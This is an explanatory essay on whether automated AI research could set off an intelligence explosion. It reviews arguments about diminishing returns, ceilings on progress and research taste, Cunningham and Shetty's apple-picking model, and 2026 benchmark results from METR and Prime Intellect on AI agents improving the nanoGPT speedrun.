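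In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that returns to intelligence might be high for a while, but objects to assuming that they stay proportional through many rounds of improvement, as Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires. As his main evidence, Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it is weak evidence about later rounds. The example also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and didn't design a computer.

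Thorstad also doubts that machine intelligence has grown as fast as hardware has improved. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds implausible. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. Ord's point about logarithms clearly applies to the ratings for chess and Go, but it's less clear that it applies to the other three.

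In the online discussion under *Summary* (Harris, 2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objects that standard growth models can produce explosive growth even with strongly diminishing returns. Jones's equation supports his objection, provided r is above 1. Thorstad replies that he never called diminishing returns decisive. They are one of his five reasons for doubt, along with bottlenecks, physical limits, the weak link between hardware and intelligence, and the principle that extraordinary claims need strong evidence.

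The estimates of r partly meet that demand, because they draw on years of data instead of one example. Thorstad's complaint about Turing still applies to them in a milder form, since they cover only the progress researchers have already made. But he is arguing against the very strong claim that AI will quickly become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. AI research could run at ten times its present pace for some years without that happening.

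### Several different ceilings

People who agree that progress must stop somewhere may have different stopping points in mind. Ord lists six, from the limits of any possible mind to the faults of one particular AI system.

| Ceiling | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an ideal reasoner needs experiments, can lose a game that is stacked against it, and can't predict some chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents |
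| Available resources | The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power |
| Training data | The available data lacks much of what people know but don't write down |
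| The starting system | The first AI to improve itself may have flaws that stop the process early |

Several of these ceilings can be overcome. Silicon chips can't exceed the limit for silicon, but a new kind of chip could, and a replacement for neural networks could exceed the limit for neural networks. An AI system that stops improving for lack of data might improve again once people collect more. Whether a stall is permanent depends on whether the AI, or the people working with it, can find the next approach. Chollet's optimum is harder to get past, because it would apply to every learner, including ones nobody has invented yet.

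Ord warns that an intelligence explosion might stop at a much lower ceiling than the first one in the table, and that two explosions that started from different AI systems might end at different levels. Progress could also stop far short of perfection, for example if a system became so large and complicated that further changes did as much harm as good.

Progress could also continue without limit in one respect and stall in another. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Ord notes that unlimited computing power might not help much with tasks with no clear way to grade the result. An AI company's systems could then keep becoming more efficient while their judgement about which research is worth doing hardly improves.

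### Higher output without higher intelligence

Smith takes Chollet's idea seriously and had suggested something similar a year earlier. He thinks people may already be close to the best possible at some tasks, such as recommending a film or deciding where to have lunch. But he gives three reasons why AI could still greatly increase economic output, even if it isn't much more intelligent than a person.

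Companies can add AI workers by building data centres and running more copies. A reader of the blog Noahpinion objects that firms don't build other kinds of machinery without end, because machines wear out, each additional one adds less, and at some point buying more isn't worthwhile. Noah Smith, who writes the blog, agrees. He expects each person to end up with many more machines, but doesn't expect the economy to grow to infinity. Once the number of AI copies stopped rising, research progress would gradually slow again, because new discoveries would keep getting harder to make.

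Smith also expects AI to help with knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, no single employee knows how the company does it. Each knows a few small tricks, often without realising it, so a rival can't learn the method by hiring a few of them or stealing the plans. AI could watch an entire factory through cameras and sensors, suggest thousands of small changes, and keep the ones that work. This would collect the missing data, and Smith thinks it depends more on handling a lot of information quickly than on being clever. The same reader doubts that watching people is enough, because it records what they do but not why. Smith concedes that the idea is speculative.

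Smith's most ambitious suggestion is that some parts of nature follow "cloud laws", rules too complicated for a person to understand but still regular enough to use. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress. Language models now write fluently, though nobody can state the rules they follow. If plasma, air turbulence or whole economies are similar, AI could make progress in areas of science where people can't, even in large groups with good software. Some of what looks like irreducible error today would then be a pattern too complicated for people to understand. For now, language is Smith's main example, and an unusually favourable one, because people had already written down an enormous amount of it.

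## Whether returns fall off just above human ability

A ceiling on progress matters in the next few years only if it is close. A field at a millionth of its ceiling has room for about 20 more doublings, while a field at half its ceiling has room for one. People who agree that a ceiling exists can still expect very different amounts of progress, depending on how far above the best human researchers they place it.

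### Why a distant ceiling is hard to see

The simplest equation for growth that levels off is the logistic equation, which Ord uses to describe how an intelligence explosion might end:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where K is the hard ceiling and k is the growth rate the field would have without one. The table shows how long the slowdown takes to appear in a field that would double every year without a ceiling.

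| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate, as a share of the uncapped rate | Years since the level was 1/100 of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99% | 0 |
| 1/10 | 90% | 3.5 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 6.6 |
| 9/10 | 10% | 9.8 |

In the first three and a half years, the level rises tenfold and growth slows by only about a tenth. The published estimates of r are much too rough to detect that slowdown, so a distant ceiling looks like steady returns. About three years later, growth has fallen to half its uncapped rate.

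Raising the ceiling delays the slowdown only briefly when growth is fast. If the ceiling K were ten times higher, the slowdown would come 3.3 years later, because the field takes that long to grow tenfold. If AI made the field grow ten times as fast, the delay would be only four months.

In Ord's more general version, the term that slows growth can take any form that starts small and eventually catches up. If the slowdown depends on the fourth root of A/K, then at a hundredth of the ceiling growth is already about a third below its uncapped rate. If it depends on the fourth power, growth at half the ceiling is only 6 per cent below that rate. Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, but he still treats them as some evidence and suggests watching how they change.

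The estimates of r for AI research are based on work done almost entirely by people, so the data include no researcher more able than the best person. The estimates therefore can't support an argument for or against a ceiling just above human ability.

### The argument from evolution

One reason to think the ceiling is near human ability is that evolution seems to have stopped there. People owe their dominance over other animals almost entirely to intelligence, so natural selection should have kept raising it for as long as that helped them survive and reproduce. The human brain already uses 15 to 20 per cent of the body's energy, a much larger share than in most other mammals. Perhaps a better brain would have helped its owner too little to justify the extra energy.

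But evolution stops increasing intelligence when the added harm to an animal outweighs the added benefit, and this can happen far below any limit on intelligence. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. A brain that uses more energy makes starvation more likely and leaves less energy for fighting disease. A bigger brain also needs longer wiring, and nerve signals are slow, at no more than about 120 metres a second. None of this applies to machines. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

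Natural selection also favors intelligence less strongly than its benefit to the group would justify, because selection acts mainly on individuals. If someone invents a better spear and the whole band copies it, the inventor's children gain little more than everyone else's. A species' intelligence can therefore stop increasing well below the level that would be best for the group. Research is an extreme case of work that benefits people other than the person who did it.

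Evolution may not have finished raising human intelligence, either. If language made intelligence much more valuable 50,000 to 150,000 years ago, selection has since acted for only about 2,000 to 6,000 generations. People still differ a lot in ability, perhaps partly because slightly harmful mutations take a long time to disappear. If strong selection had already reached its limit, these differences should be smaller.

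These replies make it unlikely that the ceiling happens to be at the human level, and Chalmers also doubted that it is. They are weaker evidence about research, because machines might escape every limit on the brain and still gain only a little from being cleverer when deciding which experiment to run next.

Another argument for a nearby ceiling is that gains in accuracy shrink as a predictor approaches 100 per cent. Suppose its accuracy rises from 50 per cent to 75, then 87.5, then 93.75. Each improvement halves its errors, but the gains are 25 points, then 12.5, then about 6. If skilled people are already close to 100 per cent, greater intelligence can add little.

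Whether returns fall off just above human ability depends on how long the task is. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time can take about 10 steps before the chance of at least one mistake reaches 10 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, they can take about 105, so an improvement of less than one percentage point allows plans about ten times as long. Research involves long chains of reasoning, so such small gains in reliability probably matter, though less where a quick experiment would catch the mistake.

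### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much it would hurt AI research if researchers were slower, as an indirect way to judge how much it would help if they were faster. They imagine three AI companies with the same total computing power, counted in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
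|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Normal mix at a leading AI company | World's 100 best |
| Working time, day and night | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Total labour, in researcher-years | 16 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

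AutomatedCorp is an imagined company with 200,000 AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people, which gives them 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, but adds even more researchers. They infer that this step should speed up algorithmic progress at least about 10 times, and their best guess is 20.

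A 20-fold speed-up already allows for steeply diminishing returns. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labour as NormalCorp. If we ignore differences in ability, a 20-fold speed-up means that each doubling of labour makes progress only 30 per cent faster. For a tenfold speed-up, the figure is 23 per cent. Someone who expects AutomatedCorp to be only twice as fast has to believe that each doubling adds just 6 per cent. That could hold above NormalCorp's level of labour, but if it also held below that level, SlowCorp would make well over half as much progress in a week as NormalCorp makes in a year.

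The speed-up might not last. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that returns could fall quickly once it starts. But if the speed-up is more than 20-fold, they find it hard to see how returns could be low enough to prevent three years' worth of AI progress within one year.

The two steps might not be similar, since more labour could help a great deal up to about our level and very little beyond it. Greenblatt and Lifland respond by imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do, whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, and who have as much computing power as we do. In the aliens' version of the thought experiment, NormalCorp is like our SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp is roughly our NormalCorp. If the aliens decided that extra labour would stop helping just above their own level, they would be wrong. Unless we have a specific reason to think our position is different,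 we shouldn't be confident that returns stop just above our level.

The argument can't hold at every level. Aliens 50 times as fast as we are could repeat it, as could aliens 50 times as fast as them, until eventually a group at the ceiling made the same argument, and it would be wrong. The argument does shift the burden of proof to anyone who thinks the ceiling is just above human ability, but evidence about how research works could meet that burden.

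### Where the comparison is uneven

Greenblatt and Lifland list several ways in which the step down from NormalCorp to SlowCorp might hurt more than the step up to AutomatedCorp helps. The most obvious is that large groups duplicate more of each other's work. They allow for this by making SlowCorp only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp 50 times larger. If progress rises with the number of workers to the power 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, and to the power 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, each increase in size multiplies progress by a little over 3.

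People also lose time getting started and switching between tasks, which matters more in a week than in a year, so a year of work can achieve more than 50 times what a week does. Fifty years may have a similar advantage over one year, but Greenblatt and Lifland expect it to be smaller. They suggest making up for this difference by giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total computing power.

The best researchers may matter much more than typical ones. SlowCorp loses everyone above the median, while AutomatedCorp gains many researchers as good as the best but none better. If a company mostly needs a few excellent people to set its direction, SlowCorp's loss is larger than AutomatedCorp's gain. Greenblatt and Lifland could have balanced this by making AutomatedCorp's best researchers superhuman, but decided against it because such researchers are hard to imagine and because the first fully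 automated company is more likely to have many researchers at the level of the best humans.

A company should divide its budget between people and chips so that another dollar helps about as much whichever it buys, and a big move away from that balance in either direction may be wasteful. A farm would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water, but hardly any more with 100 times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes a big difference in AI. The computing power available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and adding more still helps. Companies also can't hire people who think 50 times as fast, so there is no reason for researchers' present speed to be the optimum.

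That history is less reassuring if the scarce input is experiments close to the largest scale. The number of these experiments may have grown very little, because the largest systems grew along with the computing power. Brilliant researchers, however many, might not have been able to invent today's reasoning systems by experimenting only on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. If small experiments teach too little, AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final system and run many experiments near that size. In one rough estimate, this would mean training the final system with a thousandth of the computation, a loss equal to a little over four years of progress in algorithms. A company with a 20-fold speed-up would make up that loss in a few months.

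Greenblatt and Lifland question how anyone could be confident from the details of AI research, without experiments that vary the amount of labour, that companies already use their chips about as well as possible. They accept that at some extreme, researchers would already have done all the useful theory and chosen the best possible experiments, so more thinking would add nothing. They see no particular reason to believe we are near that extreme.

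A commenter on the essay raised a more damaging objection, that the comparison is unfair to SlowCorp. Its 800 employees suddenly have 625,000 chips each and one week to use them, which is too short even for an ordinary large training run. They would struggle mainly because they inherited methods designed for a completely different mix of people and chips. A SlowCorp that had always worked under these conditions would have automated the tuning of its systems and learned to finish large training runs in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter couldn't guess by how much.

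Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore some of these difficulties, such as whether a training run can fit into a week. But their figure of 10 comes from intuition, and people may be unable to remove one cause of SlowCorp's troubles from an intuition while keeping the rest. The slow aliens add to the problem because they would have spent their whole history adapting to their own speed. The argument from symmetry therefore applies to a SlowCorp that has also adapted, and nobody has a clear intuition about that version. The thought experiment is a good reason to distrust confident claims that returns stop at the human level, but a poor way to choose between a speed-up of 5 and one of 20.

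### Judgement beyond the human range

Nobody at AutomatedCorp is better at research than the best people alive, so the thought experiment is only about the speed and number of researchers. It can't show what happens when AI systems become better than any person at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments, a skill AI researchers often call "research taste."

Skill at choosing experiments matters most when chips are scarce. A company with enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month can't run more by adding researchers, but it can choose better experiments. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* quotes a passage on this from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about AI taking over AI research. Without better selection of experiments, the scenario predicts "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

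Some of the same people, including Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, released the AI Futures Model at the end of 2025. It has an explicit rule for the value of better judgement. The value a researcher gets from each experiment rises exponentially with the researcher's ability, measured in standard deviations above the median human researcher. Someone at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations up, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, so each standard deviation multiplies the value by about 1.5. The same rule applies above the human range.

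| Standard deviations above the median | Value of each experiment, compared with the median researcher's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3.1 (about the best of 1,000 researchers) | 3.7 |
| 6.2 | 14 |
| 9.3 | 51 |

The last row roughly matches the model's definition of a "superintelligent AI researcher", one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. On a bell curve, nobody among eight billion people would be that far up. The model includes an eventual limit on judgement, but that limit has little effect near the human range.

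The evidence for the exponential rule is a survey with 12 respondents. Their answers implied that a standard deviation of judgement near the top of the human range is worth about as much as the average standard deviation across the whole upper half. The ratio was 1.01 or 0.95, depending on how many researchers the calculation assumed. This is mild evidence that returns to judgement don't fall off within the human range. It can't show that they hold up at 9 standard deviations, and one reader of the model said he had no idea whether a researcher at that level would find ideas 50 times better.

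The forecast depends heavily on the answer. Let m be the number of times judgement doubles when effective compute doubles. Effective compute is the computation that today's methods would need to train an equally good system. Better judgement alone can sustain acceleration only if m is greater than β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of the research speed-up takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. Lifland's middle estimates are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling takes about 20 per cent longer than the last.

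If instead it takes two standard deviations above the best human to get the gain that one used to give, m falls to 0.124 and each doubling takes almost three times as long as the one before, so the loop dies out almost immediately. If each standard deviation gives one and a half times the original gain, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last and progress accelerates. A modest change in returns just above the human level can therefore determine whether judgement can drive an explosion. Judgement does drive one in 38 per cent of Lifland's simulations, which vary m and β widely. Many of the other simulations still reach superintelligence within several years, because the model also includes growing computing power and better coding.

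Returns could plausibly fall because research judgement depends on new experiments. People acquire it by seeing how experiments turn out, and it goes out of date as a field moves on to unfamiliar problems. An AI system could quickly absorb every textbook and expert interview, but after that it would have to learn from new experiments, and a company short of chips can't run enough of them. How much this matters depends on how well judgement learned on old problems transfers to new ones. Tests of today's AI systems can compare their judgement with people's, but they can't yet show what a system far beyond the best people would gain.

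Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden make a similar assumption in their 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion. In Davidson's example, one more standard deviation of ability is worth three times as many researchers and makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He applies the same factor to each further standard deviation, including those beyond any human. He recognises that no number of average people could match the resulting genius, but thinks the calculation works as long as each standard deviation adds the same proportion.

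### How far away the limits of software are

A direct estimate of the distance to the ceiling would answer much of this question, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) attempt one in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They measure the distance in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and start by comparing machines with the brain. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and assume that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would need 10^29 to train. If each operation is equally useful, such a system learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves room for at least 5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

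The brain isn't the limit either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing useful. They have to share ideas through language, and their brains have to meet biological needs. Davidson estimated that removing such handicaps would add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. Davidson and colleagues also estimate how much chips could improve and how many more could be made.

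| What improves | Room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Software | About 10^13 |
| Chip technology | About 10^2 with the current type of chip, 10^6 near the physical limit for conventional computing |
| Chip production | About 10^5 with solar energy captured on Earth, and a further 10^9 with all the Sun's energy |

The figures for chips have a firmer basis than the one for software, because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. If one operation erases about 10 bits, a chip can perform at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. Nobody knows a similar law for the best possible learning algorithm.

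Davidson estimated the gains beyond the brain mainly by asking people with relevant expertise what could improve and by how much, then having others review the answers. The distance to the limit is one of the three main inputs to his model with Houlden, and critics objected that the estimate of it rested on almost no evidence. Davidson replied that the comparison with the brain and the list of possible improvements provide some evidence, but agreed that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and called it "a massive remaining uncertainty".

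Even the low figure puts the limit on learning efficiency 4 orders of magnitude above the human brain, so a machine could learn as much as a person does with a ten-thousandth of the computation. This shows how little computation an AI researcher of a given ability could need, but not how much more a smarter one would discover.

Thirteen orders of magnitude is also an enormous amount of progress. Davidson equates ten years of recent AI progress with about 10 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains. He considers that large by the standards of machine learning so far, and more than many technologies have ever achieved. He thinks there is a good chance that r would fall below 1 along the way, even if it started above 1.

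Acceleration could end far below the ceiling. Suppose r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of software improvement and reaches zero after 13. If r starts at 2, progress keeps accelerating for six and a half orders of magnitude. If it starts at 1.2, acceleration ends after about two, when the software is roughly 150 times better and could still improve by a factor of tens of billions.

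## When better AI brings one-time jumps instead of lasting speed

AI systems could also run out of ideas they can find long before a field reaches its ceiling. People would then have to find the rest at their usual pace. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, April 2026) presents a simple model of this possibility. Cunningham and Shetty work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

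In one analogy, research is like picking apples. A robot picks quickly but can reach only the low branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. If each picks four apples from separate but identical trees, both trees have the same number left. But the robot may have cleared everything it can reach, while the person has left some low apples that a robot could still pick.

Jones's equation measures progress with a single number, so it can't represent the difference between these two trees. Forecasters who use equations like it usually assume either that AI makes human researchers more productive or that AI systems are additional researchers. Either way, better AI raises the pace of progress and keeps it higher. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, better AI raises the level of progress once, and then progress returns to its old pace.

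### Running out of easy ideas

The model divides ideas into those that both people and AI agents can find and those that only people can find:

ideas remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the agent's reach, the share of all ideas that it can find. This is different from the λ in Jones's equation, which measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. People and agents put in effort x_H and x_A, measured in money, and find the ideas within their reach at rates r_H and r_A. Agent effort doesn't appear in the second term because that term covers ideas outside the agent's reach.

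Suppose λ is 0.6, r_H is 0.1 and r_A is 1. With each unit of effort, humans find about 10 per cent of the remaining ideas. The agent works ten times as fast, but only on 60 per cent of the ideas. The table shows the share of ideas still undiscovered.

| Total units of effort | People only | Agent only | Agent first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 62% | 62% |
| 2.6 | 77% | 44% | 44% |
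| 5 | 61% | 40% | 35% |
| 10 | 37% | 40% | 21% |
| 20 | 14% | 40% | 8% |

The agent gets off to a much faster start, but people working alone overtake it after about 9 units. It makes sense to switch back to people well before then, at the point where another unit of effort would find as many ideas from either. Cunningham and Shetty show that this happens when

x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1−λ) r_H)]

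In the example, that is the logarithm of 13.5, or about 2.6 units. By then the agent has cut the remaining ideas to 44 per cent of what they were. People would have needed about 8.1 units to do the same. The formula applies only if the agent starts out ahead, which requires λr_A to be greater than r_H. An agent that could find only 5 per cent of the ideas wouldn't be worth running, even at ten times the human rate.

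After the switch, each unit of human effort still finds about 10 per cent of what remains. The field's only gain is the 8.1 units of work it skipped. For a young field with 8 units of effort behind it, that is about the same as doubling all the research so far, but for a field with 100 units behind it, it adds 8 per cent.

Running the same agent again hardly helps. A second 2.6 units would reduce the share of ideas remaining from 44 to 40 per cent, which people could do with about 1 unit. So two agents may not match two researchers, even if one agent matches one researcher for a week.

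### New generations

A new generation of AI with a longer reach brings another jump. If reach rises from 60 to 80 per cent, it is worth running the new agent until it has halved the number of remaining ideas, which saves people another 6.9 units. The saving doesn't depend on how much work people did in between, because in this model they find easy and hard ideas at the same rate.

The size of the jump depends on the proportion by which the share of ideas out of reach falls. Raising the share within reach from 80 to 90 per cent halves the share out of reach again, so the jump is just as large. Going from 60 to 70 per cent reduces the share out of reach by a quarter, which saves only 2.9 units.

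If the jumps come often enough, they amount to a faster pace. Suppose people supply 10 units of effort a year, and each year a new generation of AI saves them another 6.9 units. Ignoring the cost of running the agents, the field moves about 1.7 times as fast for as long as each generation keeps halving the share of ideas out of reach. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look fairly smooth in practice, partly because companies release new models often, so smooth AI progress is weak evidence against their model.

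### When jumps lead to more jumps

If agents work on AI research, the ideas they find can extend the reach of the next generation. In a second version of the model, Cunningham and Shetty assume that each generation finds every idea within its reach, and that the next generation's reach rises in proportion to the total number of ideas found. This process starts only after people have found enough ideas to build a useful agent.

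Let f be the density of undiscovered ideas just above the agents' current reach, and let g be how much reach rises for each additional idea found. The process sustains itself without people if f × g is greater than 1. Ideas that people already know don't count toward f, since agents gain nothing new from finding them.

For example, suppose f is 2 and g is 0.75, and a new generation reaches 1 percentage point further than the last. This brings another 2 per cent of all ideas within reach, which extends the next generation's reach by 1.5 points, and the one after that gains 2.25. If ideas are half as dense (so f is 1), the gains are 1 point, then 0.75, then 0.56, and they add up to 4 points. Density can also vary with height, so the process could start where ideas are dense and stop where they are sparse.

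The condition leaves out generation time, so progress could be slow even when the condition is met. Cunningham and Shetty describe this version as only a proof of concept, and nobody has measured f or g.

They guess that easy ideas are plentiful in the prompts and software around a finished model, where trial and error is cheaper. Improving a large model's main training run is probably hard for agents, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* adds that intelligence helps only if there is some pattern to where good ideas are. Explorers can't work out from first principles where to find a new species, so they have to go and look. Protein folding follows deep regularities, so a good enough system can predict the structures of proteins it has never seen. If AI research is more like protein folding, more intelligent agents should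 be able to find ideas that are out of reach today.

### The evidence in spring 2026

Cunningham and Shetty's main evidence is that agents, mostly using fairly simple ideas, had improved programs that experts had long worked on. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the best versions, made an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power worldwide.

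In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which lets an agent edit the code that trains a small language model, test each change for about five minutes on one chip, and keep what works. Over about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these changes when he tuned the code himself. But most were adjustments to settings, and he said the work was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

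The longest series of results comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The standard in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) comes from Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. By March 2026, after 77 records, the time had fallen to 1.4 minutes. Contributors credited AI agents with a part in four of those records. The table compares two of these four with some of the human records.

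| Improvement | Found by | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Several known techniques added at once | People | 32% |
| Switch to FlexAttention, a new software library | People | 30% |
| Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model as it learns) | People | 21% |
| Skip connections, an idea from computer vision | People | 8% |
| One setting lowered from 30 to 15 | People | 5% |
| Slow code replaced with faster library calls | Agent | 1.2% |
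| Two chip operations combined into one | Agent | 0.9% |

Muon required original research, and developers have since used it to train some very large models. But shallow ideas can matter just as much. METR (2026) sorted all 77 records by originality and found that shallow and moderately deep ideas produced a 21-fold speed-up, which deeper ideas multiplied by about 1.5 to reach the total of 31-fold. An agent that could find every shallow and moderately deep idea would therefore have achieved most of the speed-up, although many of those ideas came from research that people elsewhere had to do first.

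The comparison in the table is also unfair to the agents. People made the large improvements early, when there was more left to gain, and the agents started later. METR concluded that the four agent records looked much like recent human ones, and that four are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. One agent discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months, which no human contributor had noticed.

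The mathematician Terence Tao described a similar pattern in mathematics. After AI had helped solve about fifty of Paul Erdős's open problems, with around six hundred left, Tao thought it was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". He compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres. They quickly get over all the low walls in a mountain range, and may get over a few more after the next big advance, but they are very bad at the partial progress people rely on to climb higher. By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, a much larger advance than getting over "a few more" walls.

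From evidence like this, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by about as much as a professional does in a week before further progress required better agents. Elsewhere in the article, they put the figure at a month.

### Do agents hit a wall?

In July, METR (2026) tested the model on the speedrun. Six AI models started from the March record, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and experiments. METR compared them with people, who need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement.

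The apparent gains from two older models disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Of the two best models, GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5 per cent faster. Opus 4.8 gave better value than people for budgets up to about $3,300, above which people did better. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 50 to 60 per cent of these gains, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

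These results fit a fast start followed by a slowdown, but they don't clearly show a ceiling. For the newer models, METR found that each doubling of spending brought a roughly similar gain, even at thousands of dollars. If an agent can find only a fixed set of ideas, another doubling should eventually bring almost no gain.

The break-even budget is also very uncertain. It falls from $3,300 to $120 if people need only $1,000 for each 1 per cent, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. METR probably underestimated the human cost, because contributors also spent time reading papers and discussing ideas. Its agents were also wasteful, spending 70 to 90 per cent of most budgets on experiments.

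Newer AI models did far better on a related contest to train a model in as few steps as possible, in which contestants mainly change the optimizer. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts in August 2026 by 18 AI models with no internet access. They started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, while the best human entry at the time needed 2,600. The table shows what share of that gap four of the models closed.

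| Model | After 24 hours | At the end of its run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% (1.1 days) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% (3.0 days) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% (2.9 days) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% (8.7 days) |

Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 8 percentage points after a day, so the order of the top two could be luck. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is probably real, and is the kind of jump Cunningham and Shetty expect from a new generation. Fable 5 slowed from 280 steps saved on the first day to about 37 a day after that, but it was still improving in its second week.

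Prime Intellect was struck by how few of the ideas were new. Every winning method resembled something in the existing literature, and different models mostly found the same methods. The best models were better at running experiments. They repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed earlier, and removed changes that no longer helped. So an agent can get more than four fifths of the way to the human record without a fundamentally new idea, although it may have learned about some of the methods in training.

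The limit on how far agents could get showed more clearly when they had to be original. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported on about 10,000 training runs by two agents over two weeks. One agent beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60 steps, using ideas that people had published. When the agents could use only new ideas, they failed to improve on the starting method. By August, the best human entry took 390 fewer steps than the best one in May.

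Other systems have improved on work that agents had already done. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports June results for an automated system that proposes ideas, tests them and combines the best. On Karpathy's autoresearch task, dozens of people and hundreds of agents had already built on one another's solutions. Their best solution needed about 1.3 times as much training time as the Recursive system's to match the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run. Recursive's system also cut the main speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. The model predicts such gains if the new system has a longer reach, but they could also mean that the earlier agents hadn't searched thoroughly.

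An improvement of 2.2 seconds is not trivial, because people now progress in small steps too. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students took 0.6 seconds off the record in May after dozens of failed experiments. METR found that each 1 per cent improvement kept taking about the same human effort while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. That supports the model's assumption that people keep finding ideas at a steady proportional rate, at least over this short range.

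### What the model leaves out

Cunningham and Shetty count only what agents do on their own, but AI also helps people do research. In the example, if AI made people 50 per cent more productive, r_H would rise from 0.1 to 0.15 and stay there. After about 16 units of human effort, the gain from this increase would exceed the agent's one-time jump. METR's test didn't measure this kind of help either. Cunningham and Shetty think AI's independent work will matter more than its help to people in the long run, but they don't know whether it does today.

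The model also assumes that the set of problems is fixed from the start, whereas a discovery often creates new easy ones. A new optimizer, for example, has dozens of settings to tune. Suppose each human discovery yields a 1 per cent gain and opens up easy refinements worth another 0.5 per cent, which agents find with almost no effort. The field's pace will still depend on how fast people make discoveries, but AI will keep it 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The agents in Prime Intellect's May experiment worked in much this way, since they kept improving by tuning and combining new methods that people had published.

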